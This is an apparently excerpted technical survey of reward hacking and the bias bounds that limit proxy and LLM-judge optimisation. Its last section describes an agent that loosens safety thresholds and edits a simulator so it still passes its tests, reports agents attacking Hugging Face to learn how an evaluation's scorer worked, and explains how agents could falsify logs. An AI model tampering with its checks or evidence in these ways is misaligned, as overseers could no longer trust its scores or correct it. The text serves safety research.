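When nobody can check the truth, an evaluator can compare a text with an independent reference text about the same item. Asking a judge how good a text is invites flattery of the judge's tastes. An evaluator can instead ask a critic whether the text and the reference describe the same item. The evaluator does this for matched pairs and for mismatched pairs, and the score is

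share of "yes" on matched pairs − share of "yes" on mismatched pairs.

If a critic answers yes to 90 percent of matched pairs and 20 percent of mismatched ones, the score is the difference, 0.70. Generic filler that makes every pair look similar raises both percentages, so it does not improve the score.

With the best possible critic, the score equals the total variation distance between matched and mismatched pairs. This is a form of mutual information, and rewriting a text without consulting the item or the reference cannot raise it. A critic given the original text could rewrite it in the same way before judging it, so the best critic of the original does at least as well as any critic of the rewritten text.

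A real critic only estimates the true information. If its average score is within ε of the true value for both the original and the rewritten texts, manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε, because the score can be ε too low on the originals and ε too high on the rewrites. ε is hard to bound because it must cover every manipulation, including those that produce texts unlike any the critic was trained on.

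Xu and colleagues tested two versions of this score. One compares whole texts, and the other splits each reference into separate statements and checks whether the candidate text supports them. The next table compares both versions with the judge whose scores agreed best with human ratings on three of the four datasets. It also shows in how many tests a score did not fall significantly after Xu and colleagues removed or corrupted information.

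| Score | Correlation with human ratings on four datasets | Manipulations that raised it (of 30) | Degradations it missed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 19 | 5 |
| Shared information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Shared information, statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

Insensitivity probably explains part of the whole-text score's perfect record, since that score also missed 15 of the degradations. It doesn't explain the statement score's results, which are therefore better evidence for the method. Results with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 support the same conclusion. As a direct judge, it gave higher scores in 20 of the 30 manipulation tests, but none of the manipulations worked when it acted as the critic.

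The drawback is that the statement score agreed less with human ratings than the judge did on every dataset. The gap was small on medical questions, where the correlations were 0.23 for the statement score and 0.26 for the judge. Xu and colleagues also tested only a fixed set of manipulations. Letting an optimiser search for new ones would be a harder test.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) shows that how much information an evaluator can certify depends on the measure used. Ordinary mutual information, which uses KL divergence, has no upper limit. The paper proves that if an evaluator knows nothing about the distribution of texts, the amount that N pairs can certify grows only like log N, so each extra nat requires about 1.6 times as many pairs. Total variation information never exceeds 1, and N pairs can in principle certify all but an amount of order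 1/N². This is an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that a particular critic is accurate.

Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a score ranked a faithful pair of texts above a pair with one problematic text, where 50 percent is chance. After adversarial rewriting, the total variation score ranked the faithful pair higher in 70 to 77 percent of cases, while judges did so in 54 to 67 percent.

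They also point out a gap in the guarantee. Two reviewers could both copy a paper's opening paragraph into their reviews, which would make the reviews easier to match but no more useful. The theorem does not cover this case because the reviewers are adding shared content, not just rewriting what they already had.

### Adding noise to scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to limit how much irrelevant changes affect an LLM judge's scores. They make random changes, such as reformatting an answer, and measure the judge's sensitivity Δ, the root-mean-square distance by which its list of scores moves. They then shrink the scores towards a common centre and add normally distributed noise. This guarantees that a random change of the same kind moves the published scores by more than τ with probability at most δ.

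This guarantee holds without any noise whenever Δ ≤ τ√δ, which means Δ ≤ 0.05 for τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Without noise, the squared distance averages Δ², so it exceeds τ² with probability at most Δ²/τ², which is at most δ under this condition. The noise therefore does not produce the guarantee. The theorem sets only a maximum amount of noise, and the noise itself moves the scores.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 can meet this limit if the evaluator shrinks all its scores tenfold. But this also shrinks the score gaps that reflect real differences between answers, so formatting affects the ranking as much as before. The guarantee is therefore much less useful for picking the highest-scoring answer than for decisions that depend on the size of a score.

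The guarantee also does not cover an optimiser that chooses its changes. Suppose one random change in a thousand adds a phrase that the grader overvalues. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 allows the resulting jump in the score because such changes are so rare, but an optimiser could make that change every time.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on a benchmark of 500 questions. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.99 with the original rankings, mostly above 0.8. These correlations measure how much of the original ranking was preserved, but don't test whether the new ranking is more accurate.

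In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) instead add noise during selection. Their method draws n answers, adds Gumbel noise of scale s to each proxy score and returns the answer with the highest total. The Gumbel noise makes this equivalent to the softened best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues studied.

As n grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches P(x)e^{U(x)/s}, normalised. If the error X is normal with standard deviation σ and independent of the true value, multiplying its density by e^{X/s} raises its mean by σ²/s. The bias therefore approaches σ²/s instead of growing without limit as it does under ordinary best-of-n. With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.25, it approaches 1 point. This result, like the one for KL budgets, does not cover heavy-tailed errors.

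Jain and colleagues designed the noise mainly to protect the people whose judgements trained the reward model. Differential privacy, the standard they use, limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of each output. It does not hide an error that the model learned from many people, so the privacy guarantee alone does not limit bias.

They also tested a rule that rejects every answer below a threshold and accepts others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. This rule penalises chi-squared divergence, and its noiseless version comes from earlier work. The next table gives some of their results for 4,096 draws, as the percentage change in accuracy from the base model.

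| Task and reward model | Best-of-n | Best-of-n with noise | Threshold rule with noise | Threshold rule without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Oasst | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| School maths, Llama | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| MMLU, Llama | −12.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| MMLU, Armo | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

Adding noise prevented large losses when the reward model was poor but reduced the gain when the reward model was good. Best-of-n did better without noise in 7 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, although many of these differences are within the margin of error. The threshold rule did better without noise in 11 of the 12. An evaluator who doesn't need privacy should therefore prefer the threshold rule without noise.

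### Pessimistic scores

The threshold rule limits how strongly the system selects for high scores, wherever the errors are. An evaluator who can tell where the grader is unreliable can instead lower the score there. Let a(x) be a penalty at least as large as the possible error on x in either direction, and choose the candidate with the highest U − a. If y is the chosen candidate and z is the one with the highest true value, then

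V(y) ≥ U(y) − a(y) ≥ U(z) − a(z) ≥ V(z) − 2a(z).

The loss from choosing y is thus at most twice the penalty on the best candidate. This holds however badly the grader overrates other candidates, as long as their penalties are large enough to cover the error. Suppose an answer truly worth 5 scores 15 and has a penalty of 10, while a sound answer scores 8 and has a penalty of 1. The pessimistic scores are 5 and 7, so the sound answer wins.

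It is hard to find a penalty that is always at least as large as the reward model's error. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, base the penalty on how unusual an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. Their proof that this beats ordinary best-of-n covers only a simplified case with linear rewards, and nothing guarantees that the penalty exceeds a real reward model's error.

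The method was tested with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network was trained only on answers to school maths problems, so its training data did not cover the other two tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

| Task | Reward model: best, at 512 | Reward minus penalty: best, at 512 | Penalty alone: best, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
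| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on school maths. On the two harder tasks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was so misleading on those tasks that subtracting the penalty only partly corrected its scores.

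Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, which made it unusual in a way unrelated to its reasoning. The penalty would also count against a correct answer written in an unfamiliar way.

The method also needs tuning against known correct answers. On school maths, accuracy at 512 draws was 72.5 percent with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0 percent with a weight of 0.8. A more accurate prediction network made the results slightly worse, because it also predicted well on unfamiliar answers and so penalised them less.

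The method does not address errors that are familiar from the training data. If one training answer in a hundred contains the phrase that the grader overvalues, the network may learn to predict its features well. The penalty would then be small, and an optimiser could still gain nearly all of the ten undeserved points.

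## Assumptions the bounds share, and what happens without them

Redesigning a metric protects only against flaws that somebody has thought of. To guard against other flaws, an evaluator has to rely on a bias bound, and every bound assumes something about the optimiser and the errors. Some assumptions, such as light tails for KL budgets or a capable reference policy for useful improvement, matter only for particular results, but the ones below matter for nearly all the bounds.

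### A restricted set of policies

An evaluator would not need to limit the optimiser if raising the proxy could never lower the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can have this property. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with no tie under either reward.

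Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

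Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any set of policies that includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value, unless the true reward itself gives them all the same value.

The geometry behind Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule explains why. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest as visit frequencies change, and let θ be the angle between them. Moving the visit frequencies a small distance along u − v raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ. This quantity is positive unless θ is zero, so even a proxy at an angle of one degree is hackable.

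Restricting the optimiser to good policies doesn't prevent hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof of the theorem and shows that it still holds for policies within any fixed distance of the best possible value, and for policies that are almost deterministic. Most budgets don't prevent hacking either. If the reference policy takes every action with positive probability, a density-ratio cap above 1 allows small changes in every direction, so any imperfect proxy is hackable within the budget.

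The theorem doesn't contradict the bias bounds, because it doesn't specify how large the disagreement is. A proxy gain larger than the bound still guarantees a true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for proxies, and Skalse and colleagues suggest studying proxies that are safe under limited optimisation.

Finite sets of policies, such as a fixed list of ten models, are an exception. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any true reward, some unhackable proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its own negative and stopping when two policies that had different values first become tied. No pair has changed order by then, so the reward at that point is unhackable.

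*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their time in one room and the rest in another. Any reward for being in a room ranks them in that order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The gradual change therefore makes all three tie at once, so no useful intermediate proxy exists. If the frequencies don't lie on one line, the change need not make every policy tie.

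This exception guarantees only that some such proxy exists. A developer who already has a proxy must still check whether it qualifies, which requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies on the list.

### Features the proxy leaves out

How much harm a hackable proxy can do depends on what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several features that people value. The proxy rewards only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one feature means lowering another. They prove that if optimisation converges, it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded feature.

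In their example, a content recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement is highest when both are 7.07 and the other two are 0. If the two features in each pair change together as the system maximises this proxy, the total first rises to 20, when all four are 5, and then falls to 14.1.

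Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss has no limit. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of true value with the available resources, ignoring the features' lower limits. If this set is compact for every level, which roughly means that no feature can go to infinity in either direction within it, then full optimisation of any incomplete proxy can push true value below any level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The recommendation example doesn't behave this way, although the paper presents it as meeting the condition. Negative values have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the final total can't be below 14.1.

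The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which the loss can be unlimited. True value is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and the resource limit is

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20.

The first two rows of the table show Neth's cases, where neither feature can fall below 0. The third row uses the same formula but lets beauty fall as low as −10.

| Starting happiness and beauty | Lowest possible beauty | True value at the start | True value after full optimisation |
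|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | −10 | 4 | −5.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 allows only 0.07 more points of happiness, but the optimiser does it anyway.

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it holds in the second row, where optimisation makes things better. The theorem predicts harm only if the lower limits are low enough, and they may not be. The condition is too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. Optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

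Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then never reaches the best state. In the example, the best state has about 3.32 points of each feature, 6.64 in total, so the proxy's optimum falls short by 2.4 points. Measuring beauty as well would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Full optimisation must then leave people worse off than they started. This is true in the first row but not in the second.

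Actual Balance is a better account of when full optimisation does harm, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. If we already know that optimisation drives the omitted feature to its minimum, and that every such state is worse than the present, it follows immediately that full optimisation does harm. The condition is useful only where someone can judge how bad those states would be.

These results correspond directly to a bias bound. In Neth's example, the proxy is happiness and the true value is happiness plus beauty, so the error (proxy minus true value) is minus beauty. Happiness and beauty both start at 3, and optimisation lowers beauty by 3, so the bias is 3. The proxy gains 1.25, so the true value falls by 1.75. A lower limit on an omitted feature is an upper limit on the error, and without one the bias can be infinite. A budget that stops the optimiser from moving far also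 limits the loss, but the theorems don't cover this case because they describe only where optimisation ends up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the world changes. At each stage the proxy includes the features whose changes currently matter most and least per unit of resources, while the others stay fixed. They prove that under their compactness condition this converges to the best achievable state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. A more modest rule is to stop as soon as true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. This rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it fails if the system resists being stopped.

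### Limited capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make an unlimited optimiser safe. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

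They compare the agent with agents that are ignorant in two different ways. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and does little harm. A perfectly capable robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Let s be the average true reward from optimising the best objective chosen without information, plus half that reward's standard deviation. Performance below a threshold t is catastrophic, where t lies between s and the average reward of the best policy chosen without information.

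The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If performance is at least t, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/s) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence measured in bits, and grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy needs a list of safe alternatives, and the agent has to go through about 1/a of them before finding one it can reach.

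The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the reward of any other. The second is that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

With t = 0.5, s = 0.001 and a equal to one in a billion, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits, so the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is a lot of human judgement but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach far higher figures by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte at t = 0.5, s would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. An s that small is conceivable if an outcome is a terabyte-long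 record and nearly all such records are noise, but people could reject most of those records with a simple rule, so their rewards seem unlikely to be independent.

A second theorem allows some generalisation by dividing outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards across groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that a would still be tiny if all outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment. This seems too pessimistic for broad groups. A capable agent could nearly always bring about some outcome in which the power grid keeps running, even if it couldn't bring about any particular one. If any group has an attainability near 1, the factor 1/a is also near 1 and has almost no effect.

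The theorem therefore precisely describes one way that capability could turn a vague objective into a disaster, but it is weaker evidence that real objectives need an impossible amount of information. Maier and colleagues point out that real training never produces a perfect optimiser, even of the proxy, because model size and data are limited and training stops early. This matters for theorems about full optimisation, but bias bounds don't depend on perfect optimisation because they apply to whatever the trained system does.

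Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that a limited agent can do better than the status quo with very little information. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that choice. If some of those policies have a chance of being truly better than others, then for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information and some penalty strength let the agent beat the best uninformed policy.

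This theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. It doesn't give the size of the improvement, and a designer who can't observe true reward doesn't know which penalty strength to use. A bias bound can help with this choice, because the designer can use it to work out how much proxy gain guarantees a true gain at each strength.

### Errors that people could have seen beforehand

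A bound that uses the reference distribution P depends on measurements of the errors on P. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 random outcomes from P and finds no exploit. If exploits occurred at a rate p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000. This is 5 percent when p is 0.03 percent, so the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is no higher than 0.03 percent.

Under a density-ratio cap of 100, the optimiser can raise this rate to 3 percent. The next table gives the highest rate under two looser budgets, each set to the largest divergence that a cap of 100 allows.

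| Budget | Highest exploit rate after optimisation |
|---|---|
| Density-ratio cap of 100 | 3% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 17% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 65% |

If an exploit adds ten undeserved points, these rates give biases of about 0.3, 1.7 and 6.5 points. The developer can't tell from the sample how large unseen errors are, so they also need a limit on how wrong the score can be.

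The developer would need about 30,000 clean samples to guarantee a rate of at most 1 percent under a cap of 100. In general, the number required is about three times the cap divided by the acceptable rate. This assumes that the checker recognises every exploit. If it recognises only half of them, 10,000 clean samples allow a rate of up to 0.06 percent before optimisation and 6 percent after it.

The reference distribution can also go out of date. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what users do. The errors a developer measured on last year's users may differ from the errors on this year's, even if the system hasn't changed.

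No divergence bound covers outcomes that have zero probability under the reference system. Such outcomes can occur even though a language model usually gives every possible text some positive probability, because an outcome includes what happens after the model writes the text. If the optimised system has a tool that the reference system lacked, it can produce outcomes that the reference system could not.

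A developer who can limit how often this happens can still obtain a bound. Suppose at most a fraction ε of outcomes are new, and the rest have a distribution within the budget. If B is a non-negative bound on the bias for that budget, and M is the most by which a new outcome's error can exceed the average error under P, then

bias ≤ B + εM.

With ε = 0.001, new outcomes add at most 0.01 points if M = 10, but could add 1,000 if M = 1,000,000. Similarly, a few contaminated points can shift the mean a long way in Huber's model.

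### A budget for the whole trajectory

An agent that takes many actions needs a limit on the whole sequence, because density-ratio caps on successive actions multiply. A cap of 2 on each of 20 actions allows a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million, over the sequence. If an exploit requires a particular choice at each of 20 steps, and the reference policy makes each choice half the time, the reference policy completes the exploit about once in a million attempts. An agent that doubles each probability completes it every time, even though no single step looks very unusual.

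With a cap of a million, the developer would need about 300 million clean reference sequences, not 10,000, to guarantee an exploit rate of at most 1 percent. The developer could instead keep the cap for the whole sequence at 100, but each action could then become only about 1.26 times as likely.

KL budgets add across steps instead of multiplying. Doubling a probability uses at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, per step, so 20 steps use at most 13.9 nats. This is the same allowance as a cap of a million, expressed on a logarithmic scale, and it is enough to make the one-in-a-million exploit certain.

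How serious this is depends on how errors arise. Suppose the total error is the sum of 20 step errors, which under the reference policy are independent and sub-Gaussian with scale σ. The scale of the total is σ√20, and the KL bound is

σ√20 × √(2 × 13.9) ≈ 23.5σ.

The bound on total bias over 20 steps is 20 times the bound for one step, so the average bias per step doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. This doesn't hold for an exploit that works only when the agent completes all 20 steps, because its error can't be divided among the steps.

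Errors also accumulate if developers test an agent in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies simulators that predict the next state slightly wrongly. It proves that, on the same rich sets of policies, some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. The only exceptions are when the simulator ranks every policy correctly, or when all policies do equally well in the simulator or all do equally well in reality.

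It also limits the size of the disagreement. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's predictions and reality at any step, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, where γ is the discount factor. A policy's total discounted reward in the simulator differs from its real one by at most

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

The next table gives this limit for δ = 1 percent.

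| Effective horizon | Largest error in total reward | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 steps | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 909 | 91% |

The limit is exact for a world with two states, one that gives reward and one that gives none and can't be escaped. In the simulator, one action always keeps the agent in the rewarding state, and the other has a 1 percent chance of leaving it at each step. In reality, the two actions are swapped. An agent that performs perfectly in the simulator therefore always chooses the worse action in reality, even though the simulator's predictions are never off by more than 1 percentage point.

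### A measuring process the optimiser can't reach

All these calculations use records of scores, reference samples and probabilities. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

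Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking that a proxy could in principle penalise. But somebody would have to detect the tampering from records that the agent hadn't changed.

When scores are bounded, it is easy to calculate how much altered records weaken a guarantee. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, the average score rises by 3 points, and a budget limits the bias of the genuine scores to 0.9 points. The true gain is then at least 2.1 points. If the agent can alter up to 10 percent of the records made after optimisation, it can inflate the average by up to 1 point, so the guaranteed gain falls to 1.1 points. If it can also lower 10 percent of the reference scores, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.1 points.

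The limit of 0.9 also depends on the data used to calculate it being accurate. An agent that can edit the judged samples or the logs of the two systems' probabilities can make a large bias look small. A stricter budget doesn't help if the agent can falsify the evidence that it stayed within it. The developer therefore has to keep the logs, the judged samples and enough of the scores where the agent can't change them.
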